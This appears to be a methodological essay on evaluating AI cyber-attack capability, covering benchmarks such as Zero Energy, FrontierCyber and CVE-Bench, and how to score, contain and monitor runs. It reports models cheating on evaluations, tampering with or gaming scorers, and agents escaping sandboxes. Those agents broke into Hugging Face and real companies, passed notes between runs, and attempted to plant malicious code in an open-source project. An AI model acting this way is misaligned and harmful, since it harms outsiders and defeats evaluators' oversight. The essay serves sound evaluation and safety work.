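Each model received only an objective and began on a machine with network access but no login credentials for the company's Windows systems. The model had to recover a scrambled form of the password for the research domain's main administrator account, which would give it control of that domain's Windows systems. AISI kept the range disconnected from the internet.

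GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one more. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's success rate is 92% even if the interrupted run counts as a failure, so AISI's treatment of that run hardly affects the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Sol.

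Both Astra models have success rates at or near 100%, but they differ in time and cost. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on any of the earlier ranges. One possible reason is that planted weaknesses tend to resemble ones that security specialists have already written about, so a model can get further with familiar methods.

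### The router fault

A misconfigured router complicates the result because it let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. Mathur quotes AISI as calling this a position of "assumed compromise", meaning that the test began as if the attacker were already inside. Diario TI adds that AISI's own review missed the error.

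The comparison between the models is still fairly sound. All three attacked the same network, so its fault can't by itself explain why two succeeded and one didn't. But the fault may have changed what the comparison measures, because the models had to notice the opening and use it. If Sol missed it, part of the gap reflects skill at spotting a router error rather than at the attack AISI intended. Records of how far Sol got in its failed runs would show whether it missed the opening.

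The test still supports the claim that the Astra models can, on their own, find a route to control of the most sensitive part of a small hardened network, if they start inside it without passwords and nobody responds to alarms. This is a stronger result than the one on The Last Ones, where the weaknesses were deliberate.

The test does not show that the models could have broken in from outside, because no run required it. The measured times and costs apply to a shortened attack, and a full one would probably take longer. The design review is also much weaker evidence that the attack was difficult, because it assumed a working router and the router in the network the models attacked didn't work properly. The NCSC may have been right that the design contained no complete route.

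The fault arguably made Zero Energy more realistic, because real networks are full of configuration errors. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided, given the security practices his agency commonly encounters. But his judgement draws on what the NCSC knows about British companies, and one accident in one range is no evidence of how often companies make the same mistake. Relying on the fault as a realistic feature also weakens the result as evidence about networks without such faults.

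AISI plans to correct the error and run the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If everything else stays the same, this will be a controlled experiment on the starting position, and the drop in success when starting outside rather than inside will show how much protection the outer defences provide.

### FrontierCyber

Zero Energy is still a network designed for a test. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark whose targets are existing products, including phones, databases, browsers and widely used software libraries. Irregular plants no flaws in them and doesn't tell the models where to look.

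To keep the runs comparable, Irregular fixes the environment, objective and configuration of each challenge. The environment is the product with its version and settings. The objective is a concrete outcome, such as reading a phone's contacts, and Irregular confirms success with a hidden value that only a successful attack reveals. The configuration covers the model's starting access, tools, information and budget. In one challenge, the model starts with the access of a phone app that has no special permissions and must find its own way to copy a file from the Downloads folder.

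Nobody knows in advance how hard these challenges are or whether they can be solved at all, whereas a designer who plants a flaw knows roughly how difficult it is. Irregular therefore predicts each challenge's difficulty before the runs, using features such as the programming language, the number of flaws people have already found in the product, the strength of its protections and the likely length of the attack. It sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, and afterwards compares these predictions with the models' results.

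Many runs end before the model reaches its objective, so Irregular also plants markers that reveal partial progress. For example, a phone's browser normally can't access the names of other apps on the phone. Irregular installs an app with a unique name, and if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has very likely got past the browser's restrictions.

Products also change during testing, so each evaluation uses a dated snapshot that records the challenges, product versions, settings and scoring rules. But an unchanged version can still become easier to attack. If a model finds a flaw in June and the maker publishes a repair in August, a model tested on the same version in September may be able to work from public information. Irregular therefore accepts comparisons only between models that it tested on the same snapshot at the same time.

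Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). The success rates by predicted difficulty were as follows.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These figures support the comparison between the models better than they support the difficulty bands. If the difficulty predictions were accurate, success should fall from Easy to Hard, but Sol's success rate rose slightly, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Chance and the mixture of tasks may each explain some of this, since some challenges involve known flaws and others require finding new ones. Still, "39% of Hard challenges" is not yet informative, because it is unclear how hard those challenges were. The totals don't depend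 on the bands, but they do depend on when the models were run. Both models faced the same snapshot, but although Irregular's own rule requires dates for the runs, its announcement gives none.

A real product in a test may also lack some of its usual protection. Astra found an unknown flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox, which is meant to contain this kind of attack. An attacker would need a further exploit against the browser as people normally use it. Irregular says the capabilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

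The method also uses up challenges. When a model finds a new flaw, Irregular reports it to the maker, and once the details are public, that challenge is no longer a clean test of whether a model can discover the flaw itself. As models improve, the benchmark needs new challenges more often.

### AgentCyberRange

Much of this evidence comes from ranges that outsiders can't run. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative whose setups, test software and data are all public. One part covers 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, including flaws unknown to the public, flaws already published and flaws the researchers planted. The other part consists of 8 company-like networks with 156 internal machines, where the agent has to spread from an initial foothold.

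The researchers tested six AI systems with matched prompts and step limits. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, did best, completing 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. When it received more concrete hints, such as which pages of a website were vulnerable, its scores rose to 33.0% and 46.3%.

The hints amount to a controlled experiment, within the benchmark, on the effect of information. The doubling on web tasks suggests that many failures happened because the agent didn't find the right place to attack. But the agent still failed two thirds of the tasks with the hints, so exploitation was a problem too. GPT-5.5 is older than any of the models in the Zero Energy test, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

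AgentCyberRange is open, so other laboratories can check it more easily than AISI's ranges or FrontierCyber. They can install the same networks, rerun the agents and look for faults in the scoring. But developers can also train on the published tasks, deliberately or not, so a high score from a future model will be harder to trust than one on a private range.

### Adding defenders, users and cloud services

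Zero Energy had neither a security operations centre (the team that watches a network and responds to intrusions) nor an AI system in that role. It also had no real users, no cloud services for managing logins and none of the neglected old systems that accumulate in most companies. AISI notes that a network without cloud services is unusual today. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, was off because it worked badly in the simulated environment. The machines also lacked updates released from September 2026 onwards.

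These omissions bias the result in different directions. The missing defenders and protections made Zero Energy easier to attack than a well-run company. The missing employees and old systems may have made it harder to attack, since people fall for deceptive messages and old software often has unfixed flaws. Leaving out cloud services could have had either effect, because they add both monitoring and new places to attack. The number of limitations is therefore no reason to assume that the models would do worse in the real world.

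There is limited evidence on how models cope with defences. Some of the networks built by Liu and colleagues include security software and honeypots, which are decoys that expose intruders. The agents got past some of the security software, but they also triggered honeypots and left warning signs. In a separate set of tasks on avoiding detection, Irregular measured an average success rate of 52% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra more than doubled Sol's total on FrontierCyber, so its ability to avoid detection seems to have improved less than its ability to break in.

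Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender changed the network's rules during the attack. The company promotes this kind of defence, so independent confirmation would be useful. The range is wide, so the effect probably depends heavily on the network and defender.

An active defender makes a range more realistic but much harder to repeat. Human defenders learn, so the team would be better prepared for the tenth run than for the first, and the model tested last would face the strongest opposition. The evaluator could alternate the models or bring in a new team for each run, but staffing the runs would still take many hours. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time would require about 185 hours of watching for each position on the team, and twelve at GPT-6 Astra's would require about 511.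 The defenders would also have nearly three times as long to notice the slower model. That is realistic, but one model could then succeed more often only because it is faster.

An automated defender is cheaper than a human one and can start every run from the same state. If it follows a fixed script, it reacts the same way to the same events, but a model that finds a gap in the script may score well without being able to evade other defenders. An AI defender is less predictable, but its behaviour varies between runs, as the attacker's does, so the evaluator needs more runs to detect the same difference. The result also applies only to that pairing of attacker and defender. Model B might score 30 points higher than model A against a slow defender, but the same as model A against one that expels both within an hour.

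A cheaper method is to run the attack without defenders, record every alarm it sets off, and ask analysts afterwards when they would have intervened. The runs remain comparable, and several analysts can judge the same recording. This would show whether a competent team had a chance to stop the attack, but not what the model would have done after losing access. To test that, the evaluator could add a smaller set of runs against one fixed version of an automated defender and report their success rate separately from that of the undefended runs.

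## Deciding what counts as a success

An evaluator needs a rule for deciding which runs succeeded. Ideally, the rule records a success if and only if the agent used the skill the evaluator meant to test. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, split this condition into two parts. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the target skill. A task lacks this validity if, for example, the agent can find the answer in a file that someone forgot to delete. Outcome validity means that the scorer records a success if and only if the agent completed the task, which isn't the case when an agent can trigger a careless check without completing the attack.

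Both faults produce false successes and false failures, and their effect on a comparison is easy to calculate. Let *p* be a model's true success rate, *f* the share of true failures that the scorer records as successes, and *m* the share of true successes that it records as failures. The recorded success rate is then:

R = (1 − *m*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)

If *m* and *f* are the same for models A and B, the recorded gap between them is (1 − *m* − *f*) times the true gap. With *m* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.10, a true gap of 20 points is recorded as 17. Error rates that differ between the models are worse, because they can produce a gap where none exists. Suppose A and B would each solve 40% of the tasks honestly, but B gets the answer by cheating in a tenth of the runs it would otherwise fail. B then scores 46%, six points higher than A.

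AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models it examined sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tasks. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These figures count detected attempts, including failed ones. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published results.

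### False successes and false failures

In CAISI's work on evaluation cheating, Hamin and Edelman define it as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the evaluator meant to measure and what they built. Under this definition, a model can cheat without intending to or breaking an explicit rule. CAISI's *Background* adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair by penalising models that keep to the spirit of the instructions.

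CAISI searched its old test records and found several kinds of false success. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved three tasks with the help of solutions published online, and its predecessor o3 solved one that way. Other agents found a flag in a configuration file that was accidentally left readable. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, several models overloaded the target server and knocked it offline instead of exploiting the particular flaw they were supposed to. Cheating produced a success in at least 4.8% of the CVE-Bench records and 0.3% of the Cybench ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be different now.

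Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once. None succeeded, but a guess would have worked if a flag had been one common word. Tampering with the scorer can be far more serious than guessing. Zhu and colleagues found that in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the files that tested its work and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

False failures attract less attention than false successes. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, had to change 26 tasks in NYU CTF Bench before using it in their own experiments, 21 of them because of missing files or inconsistent set-ups. A model would have failed many of these whatever its skill. The scorer can also crash. Bulanek (2026), in *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap*, describes runs in which CVE-Bench's scoring program returned a server error and the test software recorded a failed attack. He runs a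 company whose agent was taking the test, so he has an interest in the complaint, but anyone can check it by separating scorer errors from failed attacks in the records.

Whether to fail an answer for its format is more debatable. Zhu and colleagues treat an answer in the wrong format as a true failure if the instructions stated the format. That is reasonable when following instructions is part of the skill being tested. But an agent that breaks into a server and submits the right string with an extra word has done the hacking, so a security test should accept the string or let the agent resubmit it.

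A refusal counts as a failure when a study's claim is about the product as sold, because a model that declines to attack has not helped the attacker. But a refusal provides almost no evidence of what the model could do with its safeguards off, so evaluators who study capability should report refusals separately.

### Five ways to score a run

| Method | Basis for success | Typical false success | Typical false failure |
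|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden string | The agent submits the right string | The agent finds or remembers the string without the attack | Right string, wrong format |
| System state | A program detects the attack's effect on the target | The agent causes the effect by another route | A real attack has an effect the program doesn't check |
| Milestones | The agent completes listed steps | Credit for steps that lead nowhere | A valid route skips some steps |
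| Model grader | Another model judges the output | A confident or empty answer passes | The grader rejects an unusual but correct answer |
| Expert review | A specialist judges the evidence | A persuasive report of a flaw that doesn't work | The specialist overlooks an unfamiliar method |

A hidden string is usually the best choice for an attack with a definite end. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* found that agents without such a clear sign of success tended to report flaws that weren't there. The string should be long, random and new for each run, so that an agent can't guess or remember it. Checks of system state suit attacks that damage or change something, but they are harder to write, because the programmer has to anticipate every way the attack could succeed and exclude results that only look like success. Milestones, such as the progress markers in FrontierCyber,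 work best as a supplement to either method.

Model graders are cheap enough to use on reports and explanations that no simple program can score, but they make strange mistakes. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the grader marked an empty reply as correct on tasks whose answer was "N/A". The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The sample has to include answers from every model being compared, because a grader could be accurate on average and still favour one model's style.

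Experts can recognise a success nobody planned for, which makes them useful in open-ended searches for new flaws. But they are slow and may disagree. Having two experts separately judge the same runs, without knowing which model produced them, would show how much the verdict depends on the judge.

### The checklist and CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. The task checks include clearing all traces of earlier runs, isolating the agent from the answers, and supplying an automatic solution to show that each task can be solved. The outcome checks depend on the scoring method. For example, an answer string should be too complex to guess, and a state check should cover every state that a real success could produce.

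Of ten popular benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. In one customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. Flaws can also lower scores. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, 13 of the 46 tasks in one part had broken because live websites had changed, and this lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

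The researchers then corrected CVE-Bench, which some of them had helped to build. One kind of attack extracts information from a database by making it pause. The original scorer checked only whether the pause command appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by placing the command where it would never run. The new version requires the agent to extract specific data.

Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, in *CVE-Bench v2.0*, describe another fault, which was noticed because a fairly weak agent kept solving one complex task. The agent was supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but it had contacted the server itself. The server now accepts traffic only from the application. The revision also removed a rule that counted failed logins as successes in two tasks, and replaced fixed secrets, which a future model might memorise, with ones generated when the task starts.

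The stricter database check lowered agents' success rates by up to 32.5%, and the server fix by up to 10%. Subtracting these figures from a published CVE-Bench score would be wrong. The database fix affects 9 of the 40 tasks, so it could lower the overall score by at most 22.5 points. The server fix affects 3 tasks, so it could lower the score by at most 7.5 points. The percentages must therefore use a smaller base, perhaps only the affected tasks.

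Even so, the faults are large enough to matter. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the uncorrected version, but without the run records we can't tell how many of those successes would pass the stricter checks. According to *CyberEvolver*, version 2.1.0 changed the rules again by requiring an agent to run its own code on the target, where uploading a file used to be enough. A CVE-Bench score is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without a version number.

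### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating runs

An evaluator who detects every instance of cheating still has to decide what to do with those runs. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, faced this problem in June when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

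| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

A model's measured success rate depends on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It succeeds without cheating in four runs, fails without cheating in two, and cheats in the other four. Its success rate is 4/10 = 40% if cheating counts as failure, 4/6 = 67% if the evaluator drops those runs, and 8/10 = 80% if cheating counts as success. If the model had never cheated, its rate would have been between 40% and 80%, depending on how many of the other four runs succeeded.

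Counting cheating as failure is the most defensible default. A model that cheats hasn't shown the skill, the rule doesn't reward looking for loopholes, and METR's earlier results used the same rule. But a model that takes a shortcut may have been able to solve the task properly, so the rule mixes propensity to cheat into a measure of capability. It can therefore underestimate capability, which is dangerous if the purpose is to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that under this rule Sol scored roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. That ranking could partly reflect how often each model cheated.

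Real attackers don't follow rules, and finding a loophole in a test can take considerable ingenuity. These are good reasons to count cheating as success, but only if the shortcut would exist outside the test. An attacker who wants a website offline doesn't care which flaw brings it down, so the overloaded servers in CVE-Bench are real successes for that goal, though not for the goal of exploiting the named flaw. Finding an answer key on the test server shouldn't count, because a real company's server wouldn't have one. Counting cheating as success creates a further problem for METR's purpose, since a task that takes an expert twenty hours may have a shortcut that takes ten minutes, and the twenty hours then don't measure the difficulty of what the model did.

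Dropping the cheating runs assumes that, without cheating, the model would have succeeded in them as often as it did in its honest runs on the same task. If a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, this assumption overstates its ability. Dropping the runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the upper end of Sol's ability, which helps explain an interval that extends to 11,400 hours.

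METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. This conclusion seems sensible, but it has less independent support than a clean measurement would have given it.

If time allows, closing the loophole and rerunning the task is better than any of the three rules. The evaluator has to rerun every model on the repaired task, because rerunning only the model that cheated would bias the comparison. If reruns are impossible, the failure rule gives a lower bound and the success rule an upper bound, and a claim that holds at both bounds is not affected by this problem.

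### Checking for contamination

CAISI uses the term "solution contamination" for answers that an agent finds during a test. Contamination usually means that a model saw a task or its solution in training, which is harder to detect because the model may simply produce the right answer.

The hypothetical study already takes the simplest precaution against memorisation by using tasks published after the models' training ended. Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live hacking competitions, where no solutions existed yet. The agents solved 6.3% of the live tasks and 14.4% of the tasks in the older NYU CTF Bench. Memorisation may explain part of the gap, but the live tasks may also have been harder. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1, are now old. Dates can also mislead, because a flaw's repair may appear in a project's public code before the official notice, and a developer may update a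 model without changing its name.

Solutions to new tasks also get published over time, and an agent with internet access can look them up even if they weren't in its training data. When Lee and colleagues gave an agent web search, its success rate on the old benchmark rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, and its records contained 63 cases of copying a flag directly. In another experiment, they told agents without the search tool to ignore any prior knowledge of the task, and successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This drop is at best weak evidence that the agents had relied on prior knowledge of the tasks, because a model can't reliably forget on request and the instruction may have discouraged it from using ordinary security knowledge.

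Private tasks protect against both problems for longer. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* uses attack scenarios built from scratch and never published. However, each test of a model on its developer's servers sends the developer the task text.

Evaluators can also alter known tasks and check whether performance drops. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) made 24 versions of each of 16 puzzles without changing the underlying weakness. Renaming everything in the code or adding one kind of useless code made little difference to most models' performance. The average success rate was 64% when they combined several kinds of useless code, and it fell to between 23% and 29% when they used a tool to scramble the whole program.

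The results for renaming suggest that the models didn't depend on recognising familiar names. The larger drops are not good evidence of memorisation, because scrambled code is harder to read even for someone who has never seen the original. Tests on altered copies can also fail to detect contamination, since a model that has memorised the method of attack can apply it to every version.

### Reading the transcripts

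A transcript is the full record of what an agent wrote and did in a run, and reading it is the most direct way to see how the agent succeeded. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes giving transcripts to three reviewer models because there were too many for people to read. Each reviewer received a list of known kinds of cheating, examples, the recorded score and the intended solution. The reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted a detection if the average was at least 5. People then confirmed the successful cases.

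That last step is essential when cheating is rare. If 6 of 600 runs involve cheating, a reviewer that catches all 6 but wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs will flag about 36 runs, about 30 of them honest. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that clearer task rules and giving reviewers the intended solution both reduced false alarms. CAISI originally forbade agents to look up "any additional information" about a flaw, although human researchers routinely download the affected program's source code. The new rule allows the source code but forbids published exploits and detailed analyses.

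Experimenters have to check what a model did, because asking it or reading its reasoning can miss cheating. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked about it. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87%.

Reviewing transcripts is least effective at detecting memorisation, because an agent can recall an answer without doing anything forbidden. In *Recall, not reasoning*, Compagna (2026) found that leaked files and recall of the official fixes had inflated some recent coding agents' strong security scores, including high results for Claude Opus 4.8. His employer, Endor Labs, sells security software. A reviewer can look for agents that reach the right answer without investigating, but a skilled agent may also recognise a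 flaw at once.

### Scoring the 60 tasks

For the hypothetical study, the evaluator can place a new random string behind each flaw and count a run as successful if the agent submits that string. Before testing models A and B, the evaluator runs one agent that does nothing and another that only crashes the target. Both must score zero. Agents may install software and visit a short list of approved sites, which is CAISI's current practice for cyber tests. If the scorer or the target machine breaks down for reasons unrelated to the agent, the evaluator repeats the run, following the same written rule for both models.

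The evaluator then reviews all 600 transcripts for cheating. Suppose A has 150 honest successes in 300 runs and 3 successes by cheating, while B has 180 and 15. D is 30/300, or 10 points, if cheating counts as failure, and 42/300, or 14 points, if it counts as success. The rule least favourable to B would count only A's cheating as success, and B would still lead by 27/300, or 9 points, so the choice of rule can't change which model did better in this case.

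## Keeping runs independent and contained

B's lead over A in the hypothetical study comes from 600 runs, each counted as a separate trial. That is correct only if no run affects another. The runs also have to stay inside the test environment. An agent that reaches the open internet is no longer working on the problem the evaluator set, so its run is not a valid measurement, and it may attack someone who never agreed to take part.

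### How one run can help another

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that when RAND retested its attack sequences with newer models, one model saved time and money by using progress another model had already made. They treat this as a capability, since real attackers could use it against systems that are only partly repaired. But it makes a comparison of models unfair, because the second model had an easier task than the first.

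The effect on a score can be large. Suppose model A has a 20% chance of solving a hard task in any one run. With five independent runs, its expected solve rate on that task is 20%. Now suppose the runs take place together and any run that finds the solution passes it to the others. All five succeed if at least one of them finds it, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 67%

The expected score has more than tripled, although the model is no more skilled. The five results also always agree, so they contain no more information than a single run.

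OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI had intended to work alone exchanged notes through a shared internal service for installing software. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 exploitation tasks. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The sharing was therefore concentrated on the hardest tasks, which are the ones that distinguish the strongest models.

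The standard precaution is to restore the target from a snapshot, or saved copy, before every run. Simultaneous runs also need their own copies of the target and its network. But restoring a snapshot does not undo changes to anything outside it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent in its tests that summer left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI rebuilt its shared service in early July, which erased the notes left there, but within days the agents had found another way to leave messages on it.

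The evaluator should list everything that two runs can both reach, including software mirrors, the scorer and any notes the scaffold saves, and copy each item for each run or make it read-only. To check the reset, the evaluator can reset the environment after an agent solves a task, then run an agent that does nothing. If that agent scores above zero, the reset has failed. The evaluator can also place a harmless marker in one run and search for it from another.

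The evaluator randomises the order of the runs to deal with influences that can't be reset. If A's 300 runs took place in one week and B's in the next, a slower server or an unannounced update to the developer's systems could affect only one model. Shuffling the ten runs of each task, five by A and five by B, gives both models the same conditions on average. But it doesn't prevent errors from a target that keeps traces of earlier attacks. Both models would benefit from earlier successes, but the weaker one has more failures that could become successes, so the gap between them would probably shrink.

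Runs can also affect each other by competing for the same machines. If a run is limited to one hour, and each command takes the model 30 seconds to choose and the machine 30 seconds to run, the agent can issue 60 commands. If other runs slow the machine so that each command takes 90 seconds to run, the agent can issue only 30. A comparison between two models can be unfair even if their machines slow down equally, because a model that uses many short commands loses more than one that uses a few long ones. In OpenAI's case, the agents used the shared service so heavily that it went down on 4 July, and any run that still needed to install software could have failed for that reason alone.

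A token limit avoids most of this problem and is the better choice unless the claim concerns speed. Evaluators still need a time limit because programs can hang. In RAND's retest, people had to step in when this happened. Evaluators can reserve the same processing power and memory for every run, cap the number of simultaneous runs, set the time limit well above what a normal run needs, and report timeouts separately from other failures.

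### Three failures of containment

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under test had acted against outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review the company began because of OpenAI's disclosure.

| Tester | Setting | Failure of control | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal test of a research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, without internet access | Agents got past the network controls through unknown flaws in a shared service | Agents broke into Hugging Face and ran code on dozens of its servers |
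| Anthropic | Hacking puzzles from Irregular, with prompts stating that there was no internet access | A misunderstanding between the two companies left the connection open | Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations |
| AISI | 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges, with internet access allowed | No live monitoring of the runs and no instruction to leave outsiders alone | An agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and a human maintainer refused it |

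OpenAI's agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Most already had the right answer through cheating, but some had read the benchmark's public materials and expected the scorer to check their method too, so they kept attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the answer, which is why the company says the attack did not improve scores. But this also implies that the answers the agents had already obtained by cheating would have counted as successes, and anyone who looked only at the scores could have mistaken those successes for skill at exploitation.

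Anthropic's three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, so leaving them out would barely change an average score. In four of the six, the agent had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company of the same name, which provides no evidence about the assigned task. A bigger concern for the scores is runs in which an agent quietly used the open connection to look up a solution. The count of six covers only break-ins, so it doesn't include these runs.

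In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The same assessment shows why single incidents are a poor basis for comparing models. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic cautioned in July that this was not a controlled comparison. When Anthropic later restarted the research model from points in the same transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the repeats, so the original stop may have been luck.

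Of AISI's 122 runs, 10 contained unsanctioned actions. Nine of these were among the 43 runs by Claude Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). But AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained line of activity, in which later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, and 21% is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, so failures in those runs are poor evidence about its skill.

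### Requirements for a contained run

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices the company now asks of every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test runs in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) whose only outside connection is to the model. The evaluator verifies this before every evaluation. In Anthropic's incidents, both companies believed that outside access was closed, but trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox would have shown that it was open. Zero Energy's router fault also went unnoticed until after the runs.

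OpenAI's failure was harder to catch because the direct route to the internet was closed and the agents went through a service they were allowed to use. The evaluator therefore has to treat every reachable service as part of the boundary. Anthropic asks partners to let the model under test search the sandbox for weaknesses first, offline and under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. A search that finds nothing does not prove the sandbox is safe, since OpenAI had also tested its sandbox before the failure.

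Partners must also confirm that every task has a solution, since agents facing a broken or impossible task tend to look for other ways to complete it. In the hypothetical study, the reference exploits mostly confirm this, provided the evaluator also checks that the target is running when each run starts. OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the unauthorised exchange the more reasoning they did, so the results of a containment test with a small token budget may not hold for longer runs with a larger one.

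The evaluator should state in writing which targets, actions and network connections are in scope. Anthropic recommends phrasing the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If a claim is false, the agent may conclude that the real systems it finds are part of the exercise, whereas an instruction still applies. OpenAI found that adding its production scaffold and instructions could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, but it changed both together, so the effect of the instructions alone is unknown.

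Runs also need live monitoring. At AISI, the unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but general security monitoring detected it only on 28 July. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved its monitoring.

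Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough either. Anthropic's trial of monitors that review transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify its targets as simulated. A rule that ends any run with unexpected outside traffic avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, live monitors that block the action, end the task and alert a person reliably caught such behaviour.

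Monitors can also distort the measurement. If a false alarm stops an honest run by B that would have succeeded, B's success count will be too low. The evaluator should record stopped runs as a separate category, review each one, and follow a rule written in advance for repeating or counting them.

Alerts help contain a run only if staff act on them. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI traced an alert to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Another team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or failed to act on. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity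 unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

Each evaluation should therefore have one named person who receives the alerts and can stop every run without asking permission. The written procedure should state who may approve a restart. Where two organisations share the work, as Anthropic and Irregular did, the named person's authority has to cover both.

Complete logs of the agent's reasoning, commands and network traffic belong in storage that the agent can't reach. Anthropic needed such records to discover its incidents months later, and CSIS recommends that government agencies require audit logs and incident reports when they buy frontier systems. Logs also help if the agent in one run of the hypothetical study escapes containment, because the evaluator can work out which other runs it affected and repeat those instead of discarding all 600.

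### Testing without the internet

An agent without internet access can't look up a manual or download an unfamiliar tool, as a human attacker could, so it may fail for lack of materials. The test then understates what an attacker could do with the model, and safeguards based on the result may be too weak.

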